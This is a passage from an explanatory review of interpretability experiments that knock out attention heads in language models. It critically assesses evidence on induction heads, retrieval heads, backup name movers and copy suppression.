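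They mean-ablated the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores (about 10 or 31 heads), replacing each head's output with its average over ordinary English text. As a control, they ablated randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The table gives Llama-3-8B's percent accuracy with ten examples in the prompt.

| Task | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
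|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Center-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |

Removing the targeted 31 heads, 3% of the total, leaves the model close to guessing on the letter tasks, so it has almost entirely lost the ability to learn these rules from examples. On repetition, its score falls from 41.3 points above chance to 1.5. Removing 31 random heads also does harm, but less, lowering the repetition score by 11.6 points. The near-total loss therefore depends on which heads are removed.

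The word-pair task asks whether two words belong to a certain pair of categories, such as a fruit followed by an animal. With ten examples, the intact model scores 99.4%, close to the ceiling, and removing 1% of the induction heads hardly affects it. With five examples, the intact model scores 83.1%, and the same knockout lowers this to 72.1%, while removing random heads instead lowers it to 82.1%. The extra examples seem to make up for the missing heads until the knockout grows to 3%.

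The attention knockout left the heads in place and blocked only each token's attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. Doing this to 1% of the heads lowered accuracy on repetition by 26.0 points, to 65.3%, while removing those heads entirely lowered it by 31.6 points. This is good evidence that the heads matter because of the induction pattern rather than some other function. The evidence is weaker for the word pairs, where blocking the pattern in 3% of the heads lowered accuracy by 17.2 points and removing the heads lowered it by 30.0. A large part of what those heads contribute to word pairs therefore probably doesn't depend on the pattern.

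Even the strong results come from labeling tasks, in which the model has to judge that a new string is like the earlier "Foo" strings before it can copy their label. On a rival account, few-shot learning depends mostly on function vector heads. A later section compares the two accounts.

### How much copying survives

Newer knockouts return to plain copying and measure how much of it is left. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used prompts made of 128 random tokens and an exact copy of them, and defined the copying gain as follows:

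copying gain = average loss on the first block − average loss on the second block

In intact GPT-2 small, the loss is 12.61 nats on the first block and 0.21 on the second, a gain of 12.40 nats. Wang ranked the heads by a version of the prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top five with their averages, which removed 60.8% of the gain. Random sets of five heads, matched by layer, typically removed 0.5%, and the most damaging of five such sets removed 1.4%.

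The loss on the second block rose from 0.21 to 7.65 nats, which means the typical probability of the right token fell from about 80% to less than one in 2,000. Because loss is logarithmic, a model can keep a good part of its gain in nats while getting most of the copying wrong, so this result doesn't mean that the model still copies two tokens in five. The copying is badly damaged, but the model still does much better than it does on random tokens it hasn't seen before.

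What remains depends on other heads. Wang had looked for groups of heads using only the model's weights. For each pair of heads, a score measures how well the directions in which the earlier head writes line up with those from which the later head reads. Linking the pairs with exceptionally high scores split most of GPT-2 small's heads into five communities, and one community of 30 heads held all five induction heads. Wang then removed parts of this community:

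| Heads removed in GPT-2 small | Number of heads | Share of copying gain destroyed | Median of matched random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The other community heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Community without the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

Removing the previous-token head reduces copying by only 1.9%, although it has the strongest connection to the keys of all five induction heads and the textbook account of the circuit predicts a severe loss. Removing the 24 other heads reduces copying by 13.5%, which is no more than some random sets do (the worst reduced it by 36.1%). Removing all 25 together reduces it by 72.9%, even though the induction heads remain intact. Most likely, several heads can supply the information that the induction heads need, and copying fails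 only when most of them are gone. The position-based route in GPT-2 could be one of the alternative sources, though Wang's experiment doesn't test that directly.

In larger models of the same family, the top five heads matter far less:

| Model | Destroyed by five induction heads | Heads in community | Destroyed by community | Random control, matched by layer | Random control, matched by number only |
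|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 30 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 47 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6% | 184 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7% | 32 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 60.0% | 25 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% | 443 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The results for GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium are the easiest to trust, because a community of modest size does great damage and the random sets do almost none. GPT-Neo-125M shows nothing either way, since random sets of heads destroy its copying too, and Wang treats it as a caveat. In Pythia-2.8B, the community includes 443 of the 1,024 heads and more than half of the heads in 17 layers. A control matched by layer therefore had to take in 222 of the community's own heads, which explains its 90.5%. Removing 443 heads to abolish copying is also a long way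 from showing that a small, specialized part is responsible. (The figures above 100% mean that the damaged model did worse on the second block than on the first.)

Model size alone doesn't determine how much the top heads matter. Five heads account for 41.3% of the gain in Pythia-2.8B but only 4.7% in GPT-2 medium, a much smaller model. Knocking out the five heads in GPT-2 medium reduced copying but didn't abolish it, as the typical probability of the right token fell from 82% to about 54%.

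A test of single heads is consistent with this. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) zeroed the head with the highest induction score in each of eight small models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, then measured performance on a copying task. These heads scored between 0.869 and 0.978, while a random head would score about 0.011. Yet zeroing them did more damage than zeroing any of 24 randomly chosen heads in only three models: OPT-125m, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m. Copying scores in those models fell by about 4%, 9% and under 1%, respectively, relative to the intact models. In GPT-2 small, copying improved very slightly.

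All three results have a p-value of 0.04, the lowest possible with 24 random heads. Saldaña Ulloa did not correct for testing eight models, and none of the results would remain significant after any such correction. The small losses would be expected if several induction heads each do part of the copying. In Pythia-160m, removing one head reduced the copying score by about 9%, and in Wang's experiment removing five reduced it by 60%.

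Saldaña Ulloa also removed the whole MLP from the same layer, and describes the effect on copying as comparable to or larger than that of removing the head. This holds in the five models where removing the head did no more damage than removing random heads. In the three where it did more, removing the MLP had a smaller effect than removing the head (0.144 against 0.466 in OPT-125m, for instance, and 0.650 against 1.652 in Pythia-160m). So these results don't show that MLPs are as important for copying as induction heads, at least in those three models.

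MLPs do contribute to copying, however. Wang ranked the MLP neurons in GPT-2 small by how strongly their outputs connect to the five induction heads. Removing the top 100 reduced the copying gain by less than 1%. Removing the top 1,000, which is 2.7% of all neurons, reduced it by 19.5%, while removing matched random neurons reduced it by 0.1%. The MLPs' support is spread thinly over many neurons, and removing only heads will not reveal it.

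### What the knockouts left intact

All of these experiments show that removing induction heads can damage copying or the use of examples. They give weaker evidence that another ability is spared.

The difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens shows whether a model still benefits from a longer context, but it can't show whether the rest of the model works. For example, a hypothetical knockout might raise the loss at the 50th token from 3.0 to 4.0 and the loss at the 500th from 2.6 to 3.6. The model would be much worse at predicting text, yet the difference would still be 0.4. If the loss at the 500th token rose to 4.0 as well, the difference would drop to zero. The model would have lost the benefit of the longer context, but the difference wouldn't show that its predictions at the 50th token had also become worse.

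Crosbie and Shutova come closer with their language tasks, some of which used labels unrelated to the meaning of the text so that the model had to depend on its examples. After the knockout, the model's accuracy with examples fell close to its accuracy without them. This suggests that the model loses what it gains from examples and keeps what it can do without them. But general damage from the knockout could lower accuracy by a similar amount. A direct test would be to give the damaged model the same questions without examples and check that its score is the same as before the knockout.

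Wang measured the loss of GPT-2 small on samples of ordinary text from the Pile, a large public collection. Removing the model's five induction heads raised the loss by 0.09 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 9%. This is the best single dissociation for copying in these studies, because the removal eliminated 60.8% of the copying gain but did little damage elsewhere, and random controls had almost no effect. Some of the 0.09 nats may be a direct result of the missing copying, because ordinary text repeats names and phrases.

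The loss rises quickly with larger knockouts. Removing all 30 heads of the community raised it by 0.51 nats, which lowered the typical probability of the right token by 40%. The community includes two of the three heads that supply the final name in the sentence about Mary and John, so it does more than copy random tokens. In GPT-2 large, removing the five heads left copying almost intact, but removing the 184-head community raised the loss by 4.8 nats, which divided the typical probability by about 120. A model in that state can hardly predict text at all, so we can't conclude anything specific about copying from its failure to copy.

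A different kind of knockout also damaged more than copying. Wang used the weights to choose two directions that many heads use and that carry information about position, then deleted them from the residual stream at every layer. This destroyed between 82% and 96% of the copying gain in six models. In one of them, Pythia-6.9B, deleting a random pair of directions destroyed 0.2%. Deleting the chosen directions also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats. Even the smallest increase is more than twice that from removing the 30-head community in GPT-2 small.

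Saldaña Ulloa tested the ability to recognize plausible word forms, which has no obvious connection to copying. Impossible letter strings are harder for models to predict than real words, and the gap, measured in bits per byte of text, shows whether a model has this ability. Removing the top induction head from Pythia-160m increased the gap from 4.324 to 4.361, while removing a random head changed it by 0.001.

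This result is weak evidence of a single dissociation, although the same head did matter for copying in Pythia-160m. Impossible strings break into more tokens than real words do, which makes the gap between them large even without any learning. The gap was already 5.88 in the untrained Pythia-160m, so it would survive almost any knockout. Saldaña Ulloa also computed a version of the gap corrected for the number of tokens, which grew from 1.48 to 1.85 during training and would have been a better test. The experiment included no reverse knockout.

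The rest of Saldaña Ulloa's work shows why the two abilities being compared must be chosen carefully. It tested whether reading and writing can be damaged separately in language models, as they can by brain injuries. Saldaña Ulloa knocked out one component at a time and measured the damage to a comprehension score (whether the model prefers the right form to a wrong one) and a production score (whether the model would write the right form itself). The two kinds of damage had rank correlations between 0.22 and 0.48, but this is weak evidence that reading and writing share machinery, because both scores included the probability of the right form. When Saldaña Ulloa removed this shared term, the correlation dropped to 0.13.

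Three attempts to measure how selective each knockout was also failed, because each index mostly tracked how much the knockout damaged the model overall. The largest knockouts scored as the most selective, regardless of what they removed. Wang's two measures avoid the shared term because the copying gain comes from random tokens and the text loss from ordinary prose. The text loss also shows general damage.

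## Retrieval heads and lookup in long documents

To copy a repeated string of random tokens, a model only has to continue from the place where the current token last occurred. Answering a question about a long contract is harder, because the model must first find the relevant sentence, perhaps tens of thousands of tokens back, and the question may not contain any of the words to be copied. In 2024, researchers reported that every long-context model they examined depends for this kind of lookup on a small set of attention heads, which they named retrieval heads.

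### The needle test and the retrieval score

The needle test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023, hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, adapted the test to find attention heads. One of their needles is a tip about San Francisco, which is to have a sandwich in Dolores Park. They checked by hand that the models could not answer the questions without the needles.

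While the model writes its answer, they record where each head attends. A head copies a token if the token that the model is generating occurs in the needle and the head's largest attention weight falls on that very token in the needle. Then:

retrieval score = needle tokens that the head copied ÷ tokens in the needle

If the needle has 10 tokens and a head copies 9 of them, the head scores 0.9 on that test. A head's final score is its average over about 600 tests, which combine three needles, 20 haystack lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and 10 positions in each haystack.

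A head counts as a retrieval head if its average score is at least 0.1, which means copying an average of one needle token in ten. The paper's abstract gives the share of such heads as below 5%, but its detailed counts range from about 3% to 6%. Between 45% and 73% of heads score exactly zero. The percentage of retrieval heads depends partly on how many heads each layer is divided into. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compared models that differ only in the number and width of their heads, and those with fewer, wider heads had about as many retrieval heads as the others.

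Retrieval heads seem to form during a model's original training. When developers extended a model to longer texts or trained it to chat, its heads' retrieval scores stayed similar to the original model's, with a correlation above 0.8. Between model families the correlation was below 0.1, but there is no reason to expect heads in the same position in different families to be similar.

Like the prefix-matching score, the retrieval score measures only where a head attends, and it counts only the largest attention weight. A head that gives 0.30 of its attention to the right token and 0.31 to the first token of the text gets no credit, although it may well contribute to the answer.

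### How they differ from induction heads

Induction heads repeat whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. Wu and colleagues say that retrieval heads also search for and repeat information, but choose it according to the context. Bayram (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* and adds that the two sets of heads need not be the same. Neither paper measures how much the sets overlap. *RazorAttention* (2024), a method for saving memory, does not separate the two kinds, because most of the heads it calls retrieval heads are the 14% of heads with the highest induction scores.

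Retrieval heads and induction heads probably overlap a lot. Suppose the model has just written "Dolores", and the next token of the needle is "Park". An induction head will attend to the token after the earlier "Dolores", which is "Park", and this raises its retrieval score. In a ten-token needle whose tokens occur nowhere else in the document, a perfect induction head would copy every token except the first and score 0.9. It can't choose the first token, because that requires connecting the question to the needle.

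Induction heads may explain why two ways of detecting retrieval heads disagreed in Bayram's comparison. One method looks at where each head attends as the model begins its answer. The other looks at attention from the answer's own tokens back to the needle, and an induction head could easily meet that test. Of the heads picked by at least one method, only 22% in Qwen2.5-7B and 47% in OLMo-2-7B were picked by both. Bayram did not check whether induction heads explain the disagreement.

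Many retrieval heads appear much later in training than induction heads, which suggests some difference between the two types. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form within the first 5 billion tokens. Bayram followed OLMo-2 through 45 snapshots and found that the number of retrieval heads stayed at about 100 from the first snapshot, at 84 billion tokens, until about 2,000 billion tokens, then rose roughly 3.5-fold. The later heads are unlikely to be ordinary induction heads, though they could be old induction heads that had become better at long distances. Bayram's counts come from a single training run.

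### The knockouts

Wu and colleagues removed heads in order of retrieval score and tested the models on needles they had not used to choose the heads. After they removed about 50 heads, roughly 5% of the total, every model they tested scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered scores far less.

With only the strongest heads knocked out, the models tended to recover part of the needle, for instance the sandwich but not the park. With more heads knocked out, they made up an answer. This would be expected if many heads each contribute a little to the copying. It also fits the finding that 12 heads in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B copied at least one token in every test, while weaker heads worked only on certain words or in certain texts.

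In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on more realistic questions, which GPT-4 wrote about single paragraphs of news articles too recent to be in the model's training data. They scored the answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. Removing retrieval heads lowered F1 by 9.2% and 23.1% in the two cases they report, while removing random heads made no significant difference. So the heads matter outside the artificial test, but without them the model keeps most of its ability to answer questions from a short article.

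The paper doesn't describe in detail what the knockout did to the heads. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) takes it to be zero ablation. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) describes earlier work on retrieval heads as masking the query, which changes what a head attends to but can leave it producing output. If the knockout masked the query, some of the damage could come from misleading rather than missing output, a problem Li and Janson called spoofing.

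Later knockouts known to have used zero ablation give the same result on lookup. Bayram hid a random five-character code in public-domain books and counted only exact matches as correct. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the 87 retrieval heads lowered accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, while removing 87 other heads chosen at random left it at 1.00. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing 58 retrieval heads lowered accuracy from 1.00 to 0.58, and removing random heads again had no effect. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) tested models given records of past attempts at a task. Removing the top 10 retrieval heads from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, or the top 5 from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, eliminated much of the benefit of these records, while removing random heads had little effect on it.

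The random heads are a control for one knockout, that of the retrieval heads, on one task, and they match the retrieval heads in number but not in layer. Bayram is wrong to call this contrast a double dissociation, since even a single dissociation requires a second ability that survives the knockout.

### What survives

Wu and colleagues suggest that one ability spared by removing retrieval heads is answering from knowledge the model stored in training. They tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), MuSiQue (questions that require combining several facts) and GSM8K. When the model had to answer at once, removing either retrieval heads or random heads hardly changed its scores. When it wrote out its reasoning first, removing retrieval heads greatly lowered its scores. Wu and colleagues explain that written reasoning keeps referring back to the question and to earlier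 steps, whereas a direct answer comes mostly from stored knowledge.

That is plausible, but the direct answers are a poor test if the intact model already scored very low on them, and Wu and colleagues do not discuss how high its scores were. GSM8K problems take several steps of arithmetic, and a 7-billion-parameter model that has to answer immediately probably gets few of them right. Suppose it solved 10% directly and 45% with written reasoning (invented figures). A knockout that abolished the ability would lower the direct score by 10 points and the other by 45, so direct answering would seem to be spared only because its score started low.

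MuSiQue raises a different doubt. Its questions come with paragraphs that contain the answers, so if the model had those paragraphs in its prompt and was looking up answers there, knocking out the retrieval heads should have lowered its score. An unchanged score would suggest that the model was making little use of the paragraphs even before the knockout.

MMLU is the most likely of the three to start well above chance, which is 25% with four options. But it also requires lookup, since the model has to find the letter of the answer it prefers. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) found two heads in Llama-3.1-8B, in layers 16 and 17, that matter greatly for MMLU. It then tested the removal of each head on a task where the model had to give the value of one word from a short dictionary with entries such as "scallops:84", and concluded that both heads are part of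 a mechanism for looking things up in the prompt. If Mistral has similar heads, its unchanged MMLU score may mean only that Wu and colleagues didn't remove them.

Length also confounds the comparison between direct and reasoned answers. A direct answer may be one token long, while a chain of reasoning may run to hundreds. A knockout that makes each token slightly less reliable will harm the longer output much more, whether or not the model needs to look anything up.

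Fluency is the other ability that knocking out retrieval heads may spare. Wu and colleagues state that these heads affect the truth of what a model writes but not its command of language. Their evidence is one example, in which the model without these heads gave a wrong answer in a well-formed sentence. It recommended going to the beach when the correct answer was eating a sandwich in the park. They did not measure the model's loss on ordinary text, which would have settled the question, as it largely did for the induction heads of GPT-2 small.

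Bayram did measure it, but only for a milder intervention. The models in that study encode positions by rotating parts of each query and key, some quickly and some slowly, and the slow rotations help to tell distant positions apart. Bayram left the heads in place and zeroed the 16 slowest of 128 dimensions in the 30 top retrieval heads, then measured perplexity on ordinary text. (Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better.)

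| Model | Needle accuracy after the intervention | Same intervention in other heads of the same layers | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.885 | 1.00 | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.92 | 10% |

Both models had perfect accuracy before the intervention. The Qwen2.5-7B result is more informative. The model lost most of its ability to find the needle, while its loss on ordinary text rose by about 0.1 nats, close to the increase from removing five induction heads from GPT-2 small. This is a reasonable single dissociation between lookup and general prediction, though Bayram rightly calls the effect "retrieval-dominant" and not specific to retrieval. In OLMo-2, the text loss hardly changed, but needle accuracy also changed little compared with its fall to zero when Bayram removed whole heads. Bayram reports no perplexity for the whole-head knockouts.

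### A different set of heads for every token

A ranking by average score treats retrieval heads as a fixed set. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, instead asked which heads were copying at each step of an answer. Their needle was a "magic word", a random identifier like those computers use to label files, so the model could not have seen it in training. They applied the same definition to each token, counting a head as active if its largest attention weight fell on the needle token that the model was about to write.

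In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of about 13 of the model's 1,024 heads were active at each step, but 238 were active at least once. The active set changed a great deal from one step to the next. The other four models tested showed the same pattern, with between 149 and 415 heads active at least once.

They also compared the active heads with the 20 heads that have the highest average scores, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The index was 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B. With only 13 active heads, it could not have exceeded 13/20, or 0.65. An index of 0.35 means that about 8.6 of the 13 active heads were in the top 20.

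Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger fixed sets. The index fell, and they concluded that even a wider fixed set misses most of the active heads. The arithmetic points the other way:

| Fixed set in Llama-3.1-8B | Jaccard index | Highest possible index with 13 active heads | Active heads inside the fixed set (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 66% |
| Top 50 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 84% |
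| Top 100 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 96% |

The index falls because the fixed set grows, even though the set contains a rising share of the active heads. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from averages over steps. Retrieval in this model spreads well beyond 20 heads, and the heads involved change from token to token. But about a tenth of the model's heads do nearly all of the copying, which is compatible with Wu and colleagues' description of a few strong heads and many weaker ones that work only on some tokens.

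Lin and colleagues then removed the active heads, in three steps for every token of the answer:

1. They ran the intact model and noted which token it would produce, then discarded that token.
2. They identified the heads whose attention peaked on that token in the needle.
3. They disabled those heads and ran the model again to get the token that went into the answer.

Removing these heads did far more damage than removing the same average number of top-ranked or random heads. In a separate test with 5,000-token texts, accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0 by the time the limit on active heads removed at each step reached 20. An average step has only about 13 active heads, so a limit of 20 probably removes all of them at most steps.

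Other heads partly took over after the removal. At the step in each answer where this happened most, between 4.5 and 7 previously inactive heads from the top 20 started to point at the right token, but this was not enough to restore the correct answer. The scoring was strict, however, because one wrong character in the identifier counted as a complete failure. If the identifier takes 20 tokens and a damaged model gets each one right with a probability of 0.9, it produces the whole string correctly only 12% of the time.

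### Why this knockout is partly circular

The more serious problem is how Lin and colleagues chose the heads. At each step, they remove exactly the heads that are attending to the correct token at that moment. This selection uses the test prompt and the model's own correct answer.

Suppose that, for each question about a long document, an experimenter knocks out whichever attention heads are attending to the passage with the answer. The model will retrieve few answers. This shows that retrieval depends on heads attending to the right passage, but not that some heads specialize in retrieval, since the result would be the same if every head could retrieve information and all shared the work equally.

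The experiment still shows that the active heads carry the copied token, or at least that the model can't do the task without them. A head can attend to a token without contributing anything, and if the copying had run mainly through heads whose attention peaked elsewhere, removing the active heads would not have reduced accuracy much. But the result doesn't show that the model has a distinct part for retrieval. Showing that requires identifying the heads beforehand and removing them on fresh prompts, as Wu and colleagues did.

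Redefining the set of heads at every step also makes it hard to test whether other abilities are spared. On a task without a needle, the definition picks out no heads, so none are removed and the ability survives automatically. One could instead replay the pattern of knockouts from a needle test during a translation task, but Lin and colleagues did not try this.

One experiment used predicted heads instead of observed ones. A small network was trained to predict, from the model's internal state, which heads would attend to the relevant facts in HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts from a text. The model then saw only the parts of the text to which the five predicted heads attended most. In Llama-3.1-8B this gave an F1 of 0.56, against 0.51 for five fixed heads, about 0.37 for random heads and 0.33 with no text. The advantage over fixed heads was 0.02 or less in three of the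 other models, and in Llama-3.2-3B the fixed heads did better (0.54 against 0.50). Knowing the current set of heads helps somewhat, but a fixed set provides most of the benefit.

### Choosing heads by the question

The retrieval score rewards only word-for-word copying, which is a narrow view of how people use long documents. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, scored heads by whether they attend from the question to the passage that answers it:

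query-focused score = average, over the tokens of the question, of the total attention that the head gives to the relevant passage

If a question has three tokens that direct 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 of their attention in a head to the relevant passage, the head's score is 0.4. The method requires knowing which passage is relevant but not the answer, and it works with little data. When Zhang and colleagues picked heads from three separate samples of 128 questions, any two samples shared at least 50 of their top 64 heads.

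Removing the top 32 query-focused heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct caused almost complete failure on the needle test. Removing the top 32 original retrieval heads caused a much smaller decline, even though those heads had been chosen on the needle test and the query-focused heads on questions about long chat histories. The two sets of 32 shared only 8 heads, while the top 64 by each score shared 32.

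The query-focused heads were also better at picking out relevant passages. Zhang and colleagues ranked passages by the attention of 16 heads and measured the share of relevant ones that ranked at the top in LongMemEval, a test of memory for long conversations. The share was 59.8% for random heads, 73.2% for all heads, 81.5% for the original retrieval heads and 85.6% for the query-focused heads. Heads chosen by applying the new score to the needle test reached 83.4%, so the score and the more realistic data each account for about half of the improvement over the original retrieval heads.

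Other definitions pick out still other heads. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) selected heads for ranking search results. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of its top 8 heads was among the top 8 from the needle test, and only 3 were among the top 8 query-focused heads. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scored heads by what they write instead of by their attention, using needles whose answers can't be copied word for word. It tested its mean-ablation knockouts on 800 questions that it had not used to choose the heads.

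Which heads count as a model's retrieval heads depends heavily on the definition, and removing the 32 highest-scoring heads under one definition can leave lookup largely working. One explanation is that many heads contribute to lookup and each score picks out a different subset of them. Another is that lookup has stages. Query-focused heads may find the passage while the model processes the question, and the original retrieval heads may copy the words out while it answers. A knockout could distinguish these explanations. If the stages are separate, removing some set of heads should leave a model able to identify the passage that contains the answer but unable to quote it correctly. The needle test can't show this because it requires both abilities.

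### Training and steering with retrieval heads

If a set of heads serves lookup, strengthening it should improve lookup more than strengthening other heads does. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, tested this with a training method called RetMask. They made a copy of a model with its retrieval heads removed, had both answer the same ordinary chat prompts, and trained the model to prefer its own answers to the copy's. For comparison, they did the same with copies that had other heads removed. The table gives average scores on HELMET, a collection of long-document tests, with inputs of 128,000 tokens.

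| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.40 | 44.73 |
| Against a copy without random heads | 47.04 | 45.86 |
| Against a copy without random non-retrieval heads | 47.19 | 45.48 |
| Against a copy without retrieval heads | 48.68 | 45.62 |

Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.28 points, about 0.7 of which would have come from training against any damaged copy. It improved most at citing sources (from 3.09 to 5.25) and ranking passages by relevance (from 13.73 to 18.16). The training also raised the retrieval scores of the 40 heads that the copy lacked by 0.051 on average, and left those of the other heads almost unchanged (0.001). For Qwen3-8B, RetMask did slightly worse than the control with random heads at this length, but better at every shorter one. Ma and Okazaki suggest that Qwen3-8B spreads retrieval over more heads, so removing the top 79 affects its answers less.

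After training, the models did about as well as before on general tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge. That is reassuring for anyone who wants to use the method, but it is little evidence about whether knocking out heads spares other abilities, because the trained models had all their heads.

The training data are more direct evidence on whether other abilities are spared, and suggest they are not. The chat prompts averaged only 64 tokens, and Ma and Okazaki conclude from the success of the training that removing the heads made the answers noticeably worse. If so, retrieval heads matter in short conversations as well as in long documents, and removing them impairs more than the ability to find needles.

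Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DYSCO*, used query-focused heads without any training. They first studied a task in which the model has to follow a path through a network whose links are listed in the prompt. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. On most steps, the query-focused heads still ranked the correct link among the 5% that received the most attention, but the total attention on it fell.

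At each step, their method identifies the tokens these heads attend to most and increases every head's attention to them. This raised Qwen3-8B's scores on two demanding long-document benchmarks by up to 25% in relative terms. The heads therefore carry usable information about where the answer is, even when the model gets it wrong. Wu and colleagues had traced failures on the needle test to retrieval heads that were inactive or attended to the wrong sentence. On the path task, the model failed even though the heads mostly attended to the right place, so working retrieval heads are not enough for successful lookup.

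## Backup heads and apparent repair after a knockout

When Lin and colleagues disabled the heads that were copying a token, other heads began to attend to that token. This is an example of self-repair, in which part of a behavior survives a knockout because other components' contributions change. Wang and colleagues had already observed it in GPT-2 small with the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

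### How GPT-2 small supplies the name

Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the logit (score) of the correct name minus that of the other name. The intact model averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

They traced most of this ability to 26 heads, which work in three stages:

1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has occurred before. Two attend straight to the first "John". Two others are induction heads, which attend to the token after it.
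2. At the last token, four heads pick up this result and pass it on to later heads, which then attend less to "John".
3. Three name mover heads attend mostly to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score.

The name movers are L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 (L9H6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero). In a test of how generally they copy, each ranked the input name among its top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

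The second stage shows why a large loss doesn't mean that the removed head does the job alone. When Wang and colleagues replaced the signal from the four second-stage heads to the name movers, the logit difference dropped sharply because the name movers put more of their attention on the first "John". The four heads steer the name movers, which supply the name. Anyone who knew only the size of the loss could easily think the four heads supplied it.

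The induction heads in the first stage mark where the repeated name first occurred, and they do not copy anything here either. Finishing this sentence seems to have little to do with repeating a string, but because it uses these heads, it would be a poor choice for an ability that should survive a knockout of induction heads.

### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

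They then searched the damaged model for heads that directly affect the score and found new ones. They called the eight strongest "backup name mover heads". In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favored the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

The label "backup" is also somewhat misleading. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that these heads move names even in the intact model when it processes more general text. When the backup heads were given the residual stream that the name movers normally read, they began to move names. They can evidently do this at any time, but something between the name movers' layers and their own usually stops them.

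Wang and colleagues illustrated a related problem with an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits side by side and answers correctly if either works. Removing either circuit alone doesn't affect the model's answers. This is redundancy rather than self-repair, because the remaining circuit behaves as it did before the removal. Researchers can't distinguish redundancy from self-repair using a single knockout score.

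Checking that a proposed circuit reproduces the intact model's result does not show that the circuit is complete either. A reduced circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the full 26-head circuit came within only 0.46. The reduced circuit's omissions showed up only after further knockouts. The full circuit also failed when Wang and colleagues searched for the sets of heads whose removal would make it differ most from the whole model. The worst set left a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so some of the name-moving ability must lie outside the 26 heads.

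### A head that suppresses copying

Two heads in the circuit, L10H7 and L11H10, attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the score of the correct name instead of raising it. Wang and colleagues called them negative name mover heads and guessed that they reduce the model's loss when it makes confident mistakes.

In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied L10H7 on ordinary web text and found that it mainly suppresses copying. For example, given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" as the next word because it has just appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which helps the model predict "war" instead.

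They first supported this account with evidence from the head's weights. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers the most. For 95.7%, when the model predicts a token, the head's query matches that token best. They then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, which shifted the model's predictions about 23% as much as removing the whole head did. Copy suppression therefore accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the output, which makes this an unusually complete description of a single head.

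L10H7 reduces the model's overall error, although it works against the right answer on the Mary-and-John task. A researcher who judged it by that task alone would think that removing it would improve the model.

Copy suppression produces self-repair without any head taking over the name movers' role. Once the name movers are knocked out, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so L10H7 and L11H10 suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference rose after the knockout. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total rise.

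The backup heads respond in the opposite way and reach the same result:

| Head type | While name movers copy "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | After the name movers are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends to it more | Lowers its score | Attends less, so lowers it less |
| Backup | Attends to it less | Raises its score | Attends more, so raises it more |

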